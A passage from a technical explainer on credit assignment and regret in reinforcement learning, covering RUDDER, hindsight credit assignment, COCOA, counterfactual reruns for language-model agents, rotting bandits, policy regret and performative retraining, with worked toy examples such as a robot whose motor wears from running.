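Here q is the expected pay for the whole week, given the current situation and action. A week with a run and a lucky coin toss looks like this:

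| | Before Monday | Monday (run) | Tuesday to Friday | Saturday (bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the week | 42 | 39 | 39 | 44 |
| Redistributed reward | | −3 | 0 | +5 |

A walk on Monday would have earned +3, so by Monday evening the learner can see the full difference of 6 between the two actions, without waiting for Saturday. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards in this way leaves the best policy unchanged, because each episode's total stays the same.

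RUDDER learns the forecast by training an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, on completed episodes to predict the final total at every step. The network can err by basing its prediction on a later state instead of its memory of earlier steps. If its forecast drops only when the worn motor appears in Tuesday's state, and not during Monday's run, RUDDER attributes the loss to Tuesday's walk. The paper addresses this by giving the network the changes between consecutive steps, so that a later input does not contain everything that came before.

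In one of the paper's test problems, an agent should defuse a bomb before running away, although every step towards the bomb reduces its reward. RUDDER learned this faster than the older methods, and its lead grew as the reward was delayed longer. The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Compared with PPO alone, PPO with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and its final score was higher on 29 and lower on 23. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that LSTMs work poorly on very long sequences, and that some of the new rewards can be spurious.

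### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, work backwards from what happened. Their method estimates h(a | x, Xₖ), the probability that the agent took action a in state x, given that it was in state Xₖ k steps later. Dividing by the policy's ordinary probability π(a | x) shows how relevant the action was to getting there:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + the average of Σ γᵏ × [h(a | x, Xₖ) / π(a | x)] × Rₖ

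If the robot's motor is worn on Wednesday, the robot certainly ran on Monday, so the ratio for running is 1 divided by ½, or 2, and the ratio for walking is 0. If the motor is sound, the ratio is 0 for running and 2 for walking. With γ = 1, running is worth 10 on Monday, an average of ½ × 2 × 6 = 6 on each of the next four days, and 5 for the bonus. The total is 39, which is the correct value.

A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference, so the method leaves the later reward out of the comparison between actions. This helps it ignore luck, but it depends on what the state records. If the state omits the motor, Wednesday looks the same after a run and after a walk. Every ratio is then 1, so the method ignores the four days of lost pay, and running appears better by 2. The gardener whose record had no entry for soil made the same mistake.

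Learning h is an ordinary prediction task of guessing the earlier action from the two states. The paper also gives a version that guesses the action from the total return z, where the estimated advantage of an action is (1 − π/h) × z. This version works only if the action could have led to every return the policy can produce, which is not true for our robot. Only running leads to 34 or 44 and only walking leads to 40 or 50, so h is always 1 for the action the robot took. The formula gives running an advantage of 19.5 and walking 22.5, but the true values are −3 and +3. Both actions look better than average, and the gap between them is half its true size. This problem is more likely the more clearly an early action determines everything after it.

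### Counterfactual contribution analysis

The coin toss also causes errors in the version based on states. On Saturday the motor is still worn if the robot ran, so the method connects Saturday's bonus with the run. In a lucky week, the bonus counts in favour of running if the robot ran and against running if it walked. These errors cancel on average, but they slow learning.

In 2023 Meulemans and colleagues introduced counterfactual contribution analysis, or COCOA, which replaces the later state with a rewarding outcome u, usually the reward itself:

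credit of action a for u = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

The chance of the bonus is one half whatever the robot does on Monday, so its credit is ½ ÷ ½ − 1 = 0 and it drops out of every week's calculation. The robot earns 6 a day only after running, so running's credit is 1 ÷ ½ − 1 = +1 for a day's pay of 6 and −1 for a day's pay of 8. Averaged over weeks, the four later days contribute (4 × 6 − 4 × 8)/2 = −4 to running and +4 to walking. Adding Monday's pay gives 6 for running and 12 for walking, so COCOA finds the correct difference of 6 with less noise.

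The learner must estimate how likely each rewarding outcome is after each action. This is easy with two levels of reward. If wear lowered the reward by a slightly different amount every day, almost every reward would be unique, and the learner would need a rule for grouping them.

### If nobody repairs the motor

All the calculations above rely on the mechanic. Suppose instead that the first run damages the motor permanently, so that walking never earns more than 6 again.

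RUDDER counts only the rewards received by the end of the episode on Saturday. It would still attribute a loss of 6 to the run compared with a walk, although the run also makes each later week of walking earn 10 less. Treating the robot's whole lifetime as one episode would include those later losses, but RUDDER learns from completed episodes, and this one would not be complete until the robot's lifetime ended.

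With hindsight credit assignment, the data would show a worn motor in every later week, whatever the robot did on Monday. The ratios would settle at 1, which is right for the next decision if further runs do no more damage. But they would not capture the effect of the run that did the damage, because it occurs only once in the data. A COCOA model trained while the mechanic was still coming would have the opposite problem. It would still attribute a day's pay of 6 to Monday's run, even though that pay now follows a walk too.

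A fleet of robots, or a simulator that starts each life with a new motor, would provide the missing repetitions. The simulated careers had them, but a single machine in a factory does not.

### Skill, luck and later methods

Much of the work after 2019 deals with noise and estimation. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) subtracts a baseline that accounts for later events, so that luck outside the agent's influence affects the update less. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses how to learn hindsight probabilities from limited data, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) focuses on the difficulty of estimating the ratio. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes successors to RUDDER that directly fit a reward for each step, so that the rewards add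 up to the return. One of them spreads the return evenly over all steps.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit among actions as if they were members of a team. The method replaces different combinations of actions with fresh choices from the agent's policy and measures how the outcome changes. Each action's credit is its Shapley value, its average contribution over all possible orders of replacing the actions.

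In the test problem, an agent chooses its moves at random, and the first move leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last move decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin decides. Both branches pay 0.5 on average, so an ordinary value gives the first move no credit. In a two-move version, when the agent wins on the skill branch, the Shapley formula credits 0.125 to the first move and 0.375 to the last. On the luck branch, the credit for each move averages zero.

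Whether the first move deserves credit depends on what the credit is for. The move did not improve the agent's chances when the agent made it, but it mattered to that particular win. Li and colleagues report that their method learned faster than COCOA, RUDDER and hindsight credit assignment in small environments, some of which the older methods failed to learn. But their method needs to generate what would have followed a different action, which becomes difficult when the environment is a company's database.

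### Why a software agent's run cannot restart from the middle

Suppose a language-model agent is updating a company's sales reports. At turn 3 it deletes a database column that looks unused. The next forty turns go well, but at turn 50 a report fails because it needs the column. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering setup in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). GRPO, a widely used training method, compares a run's final score with the average for a group of runs and gives every token in the run the same credit, so the deletion and the forty competent turns after it receive the same penalty.

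An obvious test is to return to turn 3, have the agent keep the column, and see whether the report works. For a maths problem, one can give the model its own text up to some point and let it continue, although rereading the text may not recreate the model's internal state at that moment. The sales agent's run is harder to replay, because the conversation up to turn 3 is easy to restore but the column is still missing. Web pages may also have changed since the first attempt, and the agent may have used up its quota with an outside service.

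According to Zhang, a comparison is valid only if both branches start from the same state of the agent and its surroundings, and both actions are possible there. The branches must also have the same later policy, time limit, scoring and sources of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, but only relative to the chosen alternative. For example, deleting the column may look harmful compared with keeping it, but harmless compared with deleting the whole table.

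Collecting more logs cannot make up for state that the logs don't record. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, and the following is a concrete version. An agent gets its data from a live service half the time and from a stored copy the other half, and it always succeeds. A routing program chooses the source, but the log doesn't record how. In one world, the live service always works but the copy is out of date half the time, and the router uses the live service at those times. In the other world, the copy is always good but the live service is down half the time, and the router uses the copy at those times. Both worlds produce identical logs. Yet always using the live service would give a success rate 50 percentage points higher than always using the copy in the first world, and 50 points lower in the second. No method that sees only the text, the actions and the results can tell which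 world the logs came from.

### Judging the steps without a rerun

Many methods for language-model agents still work from the record of a single run, because that takes less computation. SPA-RL, one of the systems in Zhang's survey, adapts RUDDER's idea. A small network estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and each step is credited with the increase in that estimate. On the sales task, the estimate might stay high until turn 50 and then drop sharply, so the blame would fall on the query that revealed the damage. To assign the blame to turn 3, the network would have to learn from other runs that deleting columns leads to failures.

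HCAPO, which builds on hindsight credit assignment, has a language model read the finished run and write alternatives for each turn. Zhang classifies the result as a counterfactual relative to that model. The model cannot infer from the report's failure what the database would otherwise have contained. *TRACER* (2026) faces the same limit in a narrower task, deciding how much of each tool's context an agent should retain. It credits the agent for tokens saved, minus the extra cost that a learned model predicts compared with keeping everything from that tool. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) generates a real comparison by having one agent solve the problem without its partner. This works well when the remaining agent can answer the question again, but it would not undo the partner's changes to a shared database.

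Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use the responses that the environment already gives. Their method, EFCA, scores a step +1 if the response matches a list of successes such as "You open", −1 if it matches a failure such as "Nothing happens", and 0 otherwise. A second score penalises several recent steps without success. EFCA combines them into C and multiplies the step's usual return by a weight:

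weight = 1 + λC, kept between fixed limits

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EFCA completed 95.3% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, compared with 92.7% for GraphGPO, the strongest earlier method overall. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GraphGPO succeeded more often, at 78.7% compared with 75.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 96.0% and 95.3% on ALFWorld, and 78.9% and 80.3% on WebShop. These differences are small, and the results are based on only three random seeds.

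EFCA can discourage an agent from repeatedly trying a locked door, because the failure shows immediately. It would handle the deleted column badly, because the database would return a success message, and a rule written for such messages would score the deletion +1. If the agent later completed the task through a workaround, the deletion would get more credit than a neutral step.

### Running the failure again

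Saving the environment as well as the text makes a valid comparison possible. An engineer can run the sales agent in a sandbox, save the files and database before each turn, and restore the copy from turn 3. Repeating the original action several times from that copy shows how much the results vary by chance. Zhang recommends measuring this variation before attributing any difference to the action. Restoring the copy does not unsend an email or reset a quota at another company. A simulated mail server or service can replace the real one, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

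*MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) used full restoration to train robots in a simulator on tasks such as making coffee and sorting laundry. A run may fail because of a bad decision, or because the robot's grasp slipped after a good one. After a failure, a larger language model acts as a coach. Given the true goal and rules, it picks the step where the decision probably went wrong and proposes a correction or a recovery action. The system restores the simulator to that step, tries the proposal and then continues with the robot's own policy. It keeps injected faults, such as failed grasps, the same across branches, then trains the policy on the actions that led to the most success.

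The coach was often wrong. On average it made 3,114 proposals per data-collection run, and re-execution confirmed only 55% of them. Training on unchecked proposals did little good:

| Training data | Recovers from an injected fault | Completes the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| No coach | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Coach, proposals unchecked | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| Coach, proposals re-executed | 26.3% | 16.8% |

Trying two of the policy's own actions at each step instead of one raised the values in the last row to 40.0% and 38.4%. On a physical robot, the resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 and 11 for two alternatives. There were too few trials to establish a difference.

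These figures are good evidence in favor of checking a diagnosis by experiment, but weaker evidence that the coach found the cause. If inserting a recovery action after a failed grasp rescues the task, that shows what the robot should do next without showing that any earlier decision was wrong. This distinction hardly matters for training, but it does matter for deciding who or what caused damage. Bernat and colleagues also leave open how to check proposals on physical machines that cannot be reset.

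### Letting the environment remember

Once somebody has traced a harm, there remains the question of where to store that knowledge. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, proposes storing it in the environment. The idea applies to platforms that control what happens between an action and its result, such as a recommender that decides how far a post spreads. The platform keeps two numbers for each region of the network. The harm trace G rises when a delayed harm arrives and then fades. The scar H grows while the trace is above a threshold, and in the main version it never fades. Both make the region harder to reach:

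new probability of x′ ∝ P₀(x′ | x, a) × exp(−w_G × G − w_H × H)

P₀ is the original probability, and the weights w_G and w_H set the strength of the effect. With the paper's w_H of 2, a scar that is 0.5 larger in the harmful regions than elsewhere multiplies the odds of entering them by e⁻¹, or 0.37, which reduces a 50% chance to 27%.

Hiremath tested this on simulated networks of 250 nodes, in which the agent chose how aggressively to spread an item. After one outbreak and a pause, the experiment reset the visible state and the agent's memory, then introduced the same item again. The main measure was the peak of the second outbreak divided by the peak of the first. With the scars, this ratio was 0.33, and the agent kept 82% of the return of an agent trained only on reward. Turning off the reweighting for only the second outbreak raised the ratio to 0.91. With a filter that blocked risky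 actions, tuned to give the same return, the ratio was 0.78.

The second outbreak must on average match the first if the environment's visible rules, the policy and the starting point are all the same, according to a theorem in the paper. This is close to true by definition, and the test erases the agent's memory, so memory of the first outbreak cannot explain a difference. The most informative comparison is with an agent that could see G and H but acted in an environment without reweighting. It had the information it needed to spread the item more cautiously the second time, yet its ratio was 0.98, so it had not learned to use that information. The theorem does not require this result, because a policy that sees G and H can act differently the second time.

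The method also assumes that the credit assignment problem is already solved. In the simulation, harm arrives exactly 50 steps late, and the program can identify which sensitive nodes were active at that time. On a real platform, a wrong guess about the cause would permanently scar the wrong region. Hiremath recommends audits and manual overrides, and a version with slowly fading scars still achieved a ratio of 0.38. For the sales agent, an equivalent would be a database that makes deletions harder after one has caused damage. The robot's motor has no equivalent, because no platform controls how metal wears.

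### The cost of an answer

| Method | Extra runs in the environment | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER, hindsight credit assignment, COCOA | none | many runs from comparable starting points |
| A language model's review of the finished run | none | a record that contains the relevant facts |
| EFCA | none | informative responses at each step |
| Rerunning from every turn | several per turn | a snapshot before every turn |
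| MAGMA-GEN | about 17 proposals tested per task | a fully restorable simulator |
| Regret-Aware Policy Optimization | none to trace the harm | harm already traced, and control over transitions |

Restoring a software sandbox can take from seconds to minutes, according to Zhang. Five reruns from every turn of a 64-turn task would require 320 restorations. At 30 seconds each, the restorations alone would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. AgentPRM, another system in the survey, avoids this by learning values from ordinary runs, and its developers report needing an eighth as much data as with repeated reruns. However, any gap in what the agent can observe also affects those values.

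Choosing a suspect action first is a compromise. MAGMA-GEN took 7,581 simulator steps across 180 tasks, only 16% more than a method that retried failed subtasks up to ten times. It also made 45% fewer calls to the large model, but added 5,012 calls to the small one. For the sales agent, the restores needed for five reruns from turn 3 would take two and a half minutes, provided that turn 3 had already been identified as the suspect and someone had saved the database before the agent deleted the column.

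## Options and opponents that react to past choices

Tracing damage to a decision is much easier when each choice harms only the option chosen. This is true of some versions of the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. In each round, a learner picks one of several options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward from that option. It has to divide its time between trying options and using the best one it has found. Its regret is how far its total reward falls short of a benchmark, such as the best possible plan. If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

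### Options that lose value

An option is rested if its payoff changes only when the learner chooses it (active change), as when a listener tires of a song a little more with each play. An option is restless if its payoff changes with time (passive change), as when a news story goes stale whether or not anyone recommends it.

In a rotting bandit, payoffs never rise. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, present a method, RAW-UCB, that works for both kinds of decay without knowing which it faces. For every option it computes

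index = the smallest value, over all h, of (average of the last h payoffs) + σ√(2α log t / h)

and then it picks the option with the highest index. The second term is a margin for noise, where σ is the size of the noise, t is the number of the round and α is a setting for caution. The margin shrinks as h grows because longer averages are less noisy.

Suppose a song earned 8 per play for 75 plays and has earned 5 per play for the last 25, and the margin added to an average of the last h plays is 4/√h. The last play alone gives 5 + 4 = 9, the last 25 give 5 + 0.8 = 5.8, and all 100 give 7.25 + 0.4 = 7.65. Payoffs never rise, so old ones can only overstate the next one. All three figures are probably too high, and the lowest is the most accurate. RAW-UCB uses 5.8 and would switch to another song with an index of 7, while a method that averaged all 100 plays would keep playing the first song.

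For rested options, Seznec and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as √(KT), where K is the number of options and T the number of rounds. That is close to the best possible rate even for options that never change. With ten options, a million rounds, noise of size 1, and payoffs that start within 1 of each other and never drop by more than 1 at a time, the bound is about 75,000, or 0.075 per round. For restless options, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) if the total drift in payoffs is limited. The researchers also tested the method on click records from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, using the hours from evening to early morning, when clicks tended to decline. With tuned margins, it consistently beat two of three rival methods and roughly matched the third, which must be given the length of the trial in advance.

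*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2019) shows why attribution is easy for rested options. Each option's total payoff depends only on how often the learner chose it, and the overall payoff is the sum of these totals. Suppose song A would earn 10, 8 and 6 on its first three plays, and song B earns 7 every time. With four plays, the best plan is to take the highest payoff available each time, which earns 10, 8, 7 and 7. Playing A never lowers what B will earn, so the learner can judge A by its own recent payoffs without working out why they fell.

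This reasoning fails in RoboToy, where running also lowers the reward for walking. Without noise, RAW-UCB would judge each gait by its latest reward. Suppose each run lowered both rewards by 5%, and the robot had earned 8 the one time it walked. It would run six times, until a run earned only 7.74. It would then walk, find that walking now earned 5.88, and go back to running. It would repeat this cycle, walking one day in seven.

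RAW-UCB's guarantee also fails if one option is rested and the other restless, even when the learner knows which is which. Suppose a person is planning 100 breakfasts. Each serving of jam is worth 10 and each serving of berries is worth 5, but berries are in season for only the first 50 days. There are either 50 or 100 servings of jam, and the person doesn't know which. With 50 servings, the best plan is to eat berries for the first 50 days and jam afterward, for a total of 750. With 100, the best plan is to eat jam every day, for a total of 1,000. Starting with jam loses 250 in the first case, and starting with berries loses 250 in the second. Dividing the first 50 days equally between them loses 125 in either case.

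Seznec and colleagues (2020) prove that every learner loses at least T/8 on some problem of this kind with payoffs between 0 and 1, the same proportion as in the example. The planner knows why each food runs out, but also needs to know how much jam is left.

Options that improve with use are harder to learn about than options that decay with use. In *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift*, Amichay and Mansour (2025) study options whose payoff rises by a fixed amount with every use. They prove that the best achievable regret over T rounds grows as T^(4/5), apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose two identical options each pay 1 on the first use, 2 on the second, and so on. Using one option 100 times earns 5,050, but using each 50 times earns only 2,550. If the payoffs never changed, splitting the uses would not reduce the total.

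### Ordinary regret and policy regret

A learner may also face an opponent that changes what every option pays in response to the learner's past choices. In this literature, an opponent or adversary is anything that sets the payoffs, and it need not be hostile. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in round t after the choices a₁ to aₜ. Two measures of regret subtract the learner's actual total from different benchmarks:

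| Measure | Benchmark, for the best single option a |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | the sum over t of uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) |
| Policy regret | the sum over t of uₜ(a, …, a, a) |

Ordinary regret, or external regret, is calculated by substituting option a for the learner's choice in one round at a time, with the earlier choices kept fixed. Policy regret substitutes a in every round at once, so the opponent reacts to a history in which the learner always chose a. The two measures are equal if the opponent ignores past choices.

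Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the term policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They argue that the ordinary benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one series of choices while the player secretly makes another. An algorithm could even achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into making all options equally bad, which they describe as "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

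*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives a game in which the two measures conflict. The game can be pictured as a shop that sets either a fair price or a high price every morning. Customers come only if the price was fair on each of the previous two days. When they come, the shop earns 50 at the fair price or 100 at the high price, and otherwise it earns nothing. The shop is new, so nobody comes on the first two days.

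| Pricing | Earnings on days 1 to 6 | Total over 99 days | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fair | 0, 0, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 4,850 | 4,850 | 0 |
| Always high | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,850 |
| Fair, fair, high, repeated | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0, 100 | 3,300 | 0 | 1,550 |

On day 3 of the fair-price plan, customers come because the price was fair on days 1 and 2, and the shop earns 50. A high price on that day alone would have earned 100, so the day adds 50 to ordinary regret, as does each of the other 96 days on which customers come. But a shop that charged the high price every day would have had no customers, so policy regret is zero.

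On day 3 of the high-price plan, the shop is empty, so a fair price on that day alone would also have earned nothing. Neither that day nor any other adds to ordinary regret, so the plan scores perfectly by that measure even though the shop earns nothing for 99 days.

Arora and colleagues prove that no plan can keep both kinds of regret sublinear in this game. They claim in the proof that a player with low ordinary regret must earn almost nothing, which the plan in the last row contradicts. The theorem still holds, because the shop can keep ordinary regret low only by charging the high price on nearly every day that customers come. Each of those days needs two fair days before it, so the shop averages at most about 33 a day, compared with 50 for always charging the fair price.

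The conflict disappears in their analysis when both players use algorithms that have low ordinary regret and adjust gradually. One example is EXP3, which chooses at random and gives more probability to options that have given high rewards. The shop's customers do not adjust gradually, since one high price keeps them all away. Even for gradual players, policy regret in this result is calculated by replacing only the player's last m choices, where m is small compared with the length of the game. A gradual opponent hardly changes in so few rounds, so the result leaves out most of the reaction that a fixed policy would provoke over a long game.

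### One early choice, punished for ever

The 2012 paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. Suppose the learner chooses option y in the first round with probability p. An opponent could give a reward of 0 in every later round if the first choice was y, and 1 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected total reward is p(T − 1) lower than that of a policy of always choosing some other option.

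With two options, any learner chooses at least one of them first with probability one half or more. If an opponent punishes that first choice in every later round, the learner loses at least (T − 1)/2 on average. Seeing the first payoff doesn't help the learner avoid this loss, because its later choices don't affect what it earns. Its ordinary regret is zero because both options pay the same in each later round.

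The theorem concerns the worst case, and a learner may never face such an opponent. Arora and colleagues also describe an opponent, aimed at EXP3, that doesn't depend on the first choice. It runs a copy of EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3 eventually divides its choices equally, and with two options it loses about half a point per round. Always choosing the same option, whichever it was, would have led to a sublinear total loss.

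### Playing in blocks

A guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m choices. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks longer than m. In each block, the learner repeats one option, then passes the block's average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which treats the block as one round.

The payoffs in the first m rounds of each block still reflect earlier choices. After that, the opponent remembers only the current option, so the payoffs are the same as if the learner had always chosen it. Policy regret is measured against these payoffs. In the shop, with blocks of 100 days, fair prices average at least 49 a day over a block and high prices at most 1, so an ordinary algorithm would soon favour fair prices.

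With blocks of length τ, if R(J) is the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds, then

policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the loss from learning which option is best, the second covers the first m rounds of each block, and the third covers any leftover rounds. Suppose T is a million, m is 2, R(J) is √J and no rounds are left over.

| Block length | Cost of learning | Cost of the opponent's memory | Total |
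|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 200,000 | 203,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 100,200 |

If blocks are short, choices from earlier blocks affect too many rounds, and if they are long, the algorithm gets too few results to learn from. The best block length grows as T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds, and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to know m, the number of past choices that affect each result.

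Blocks do not help with permanent wear. In RoboToy, a run on the first day still lowers the reward for walking on day 1,000. A long block of walking shows what walking earns with the motors in their present condition, but not what it would have earned if the robot had never run.

Later work shows that T^(2/3) is close to the best possible rate. The simplest opponent with a memory adds a penalty whenever the learner switches options. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), the learner may have to switch between options to find out which is better. About T^(2/3) switches add that much in penalties, while with fewer switches the learner can't identify the better option and loses as much in payoffs. The proof in that paper allowed individual losses of any size. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) establishes the same rate, apart from logarithmic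 factors, and later papers cite it as extending the result to losses between 0 and 1.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settled the remaining factor by showing that the exact rate is (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of options. Playing one option throughout each block is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's learner switches up to four times within a block, at random moments, and gives more weight to payoffs observed close to a switch. If the payoffs of both options drift up and down together, those observed just before and just after a switch share most of that drift, so the difference between them reveals more about the options themselves.

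### Traps

The opponent that punishes one first choice forever is an example of a trap, a situation the learner cannot leave. Learning by trial requires being able to try something else afterwards, which a trap prevents. Because of traps, an agent can neither ignore an untried action nor safely try it, a dilemma that *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

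In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) looked for the weakest conditions under which an agent can learn. An environment is recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still within reach after any finite series of actions. For the average to settle at its best value, they also require that the reward lost through k bad steps become negligible compared with k as k grows. They call environments that recover this fast value-stable. If the agent knows that its environment belongs to a given countable list of value-stable ones, one policy achieves the best long-run average in all of them.

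To see why the speed of recovery matters, suppose that recovering from any mistake takes as long as the agent has already been running. Recovery then takes 10 years if the agent makes a bad test at age 10, but 1,000 years if it makes one at age 1,000. An agent that keeps testing may return to a good average after each test, but the next one pulls the average down again. If an opponent remembers only the last m rounds, m rounds of good choices erase the effects of any mistake, so a short memory allows fast recovery. Arora and colleagues say in their 2012 paper that bounded memory plays the same role as Ryabko and Hutter's condition.

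Ryabko and Hutter set a lower target for environments where an agent cannot recover from some mistakes. The target is the worst-case value, which they define as the best average reward an agent could still reach after the most damaging possible history. This value is zero against the opponent that permanently punishes a first choice, so any behaviour meets the target.

Asymptotic optimality is similarly lenient, since it requires only that an agent eventually act as well as possible from whatever state it is in. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that an agent in a trap can count as successful by this standard, like the gardener left with only gravel.

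That paper's own solution is a mentor, who shows the agent what to do when it asks. The agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has seen before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Its regret and its number of questions both grow sublinearly over time, so in the long run it performs nearly as well as the mentor and rarely asks. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point but follows a separate course of events, so if the agent fell into a trap, its regret would include all the reward the mentor went on to receive.

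The drawback is slow learning. If describing a situation takes n numbers, regret over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, halving the average regret per round would take about four million times as many rounds.

### Opponents in Markov games

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games, which are Markov decision processes with two players. One example is a government that learns to set taxes while its citizens respond, perhaps by moving to a state with lower taxes. The opponent reacts to the learner's whole policy for an episode. If it remembers every past policy, regret grows linearly with the number of episodes in the worst case.

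Limiting the opponent's memory helps less than it did with bandits because there are so many policies. With 10 states, two actions and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million billion. An opponent with a short memory and a fixed rule could still respond to each policy in a way unrelated to its responses to the others. The learner's regret can then grow in proportion to time until the number of episodes is comparable to the number of policies.

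Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is also consistent, meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies. The learner can then use what it discovers about one policy to predict the response to others, and regret falls to the order of √T. This rate is better than T^(2/3) because the assumptions are stronger. The opponent's rule stays fixed, so old evidence remains useful, whereas the payoffs in the 2012 paper could change arbitrarily between rounds.

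Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the √T rate when the learner observes only part of the situation, and proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T. As in playing in blocks, the learner keeps each policy for a block of rounds. It picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with its data. The maximum block length doubles each time, so the extra regret due to the opponent's memory grows only with the logarithm of T. A block ends early if the data contradict the model, and Arora shows that the method needs this test.

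The opponent's response must again vary smoothly with the learner's policy. This excludes customers who all stay when prices are high on 10% of days and all leave at 10.1%. Arora also extends the guarantee to an opponent that never completely forgets, if the influence of each past policy fades geometrically, for example by half with every episode. A motor that a mechanic gradually restores might meet this condition, but RoboToy's motors don't, because their wear is permanent.

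## Policies that are retrained on the environment they have changed

Companies often update a learning system by deploying a policy, collecting data on how it performs, and training a replacement on those data. If the environment responds to each policy, every batch of data describes an environment that the previous policy helped to produce. Successive policies may then swing back and forth indefinitely, or retraining may settle on a policy that suits the environment it creates, which can be a poor one.

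Researchers first studied this problem in prediction. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on a motorway may send drivers onto side roads. Mandal and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where a policy can change both rewards and transitions. Changing transitions make the analysis harder because transitions determine which states the agent can reach and how often, so the set of possible behaviours changes from round to round.

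### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π′, M(π)) be the return of policy π′ in M(π), the process that results from deploying π. Mandal and colleagues define two kinds of policy:

- π is performatively stable if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every π′.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every π′.

A policy is stable if it performs best when the environment is held fixed, and optimal if it performs best when the environment responds to each policy, as it does in policy regret.

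Suppose a robot runs on a fraction x of days and walks on the rest. With motors in perfect condition, the reward is 10 for running and 8 for walking. A mechanic services the motors regularly, so their condition depends only on how often the current policy runs. Wear multiplies both rewards by 1 − 0.5x. Unlike in RoboToy, the damage disappears if the robot stops running.

The robot starts by walking every day and receives a reward of 8. Its engineers measure both gaits, find that running would give a reward of 10, and deploy a policy of always running. The motors deteriorate until running gives 5 and walking would give 4. The engineers retrain the robot on the new data and get the same policy, because running still gives a quarter more reward than walking.

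The average daily payoff is (1 − 0.5x)(8 + 2x), or 8 − 2x − x². It is highest at x = 0, where the robot earns 8, and lowest at x = 1, where it earns 5. Retraining has therefore taken the robot from the best policy to the worst, and the engineers' latest data contain no sign of a mistake. A learner that never accounts for its own effect on the environment ends up at a stable policy. To stay at the optimum, the robot must keep walking even though running would earn 2 more on any given day.

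A stable policy can also do worse than an unstable one. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b, where a policy that chooses a with probability θ makes a worth ½ − εθ and b worth ½ + εθ. For instance, a could be an obscure song on a radio station and b a hit that listeners enjoy more after a change. With ε = 0.2, the only stable policy is to play nothing but the hit, which averages 0.5 per play. Playing the obscure song a quarter of the time makes it worth 0.45 and the hit 0.55, for an average of 0.525. Retraining at that point would drop the obscure song because it is worth less than the hit, and the average would return to 0.5.

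### What makes retraining settle

Suppose a delivery firm sends a fraction x of its vans over a bridge and the rest through a tunnel, and its own vans cause most of the congestion. A trip is worth 1 − x by the bridge and x by the tunnel. If every van takes the bridge, each trip is worth 0 and a trip through the tunnel would be worth 1, so retraining sends every van through the tunnel. The next retraining sends them all back over the bridge. The firm earns nothing in any round, although an even split would earn ½ per trip.

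Mandal and colleagues prevent such swings with a penalty. Their learner chooses an occupancy measure d(s, a), which is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The share of each action within a state gives the policy. In every round, the learner maximises this quantity in the latest environment:

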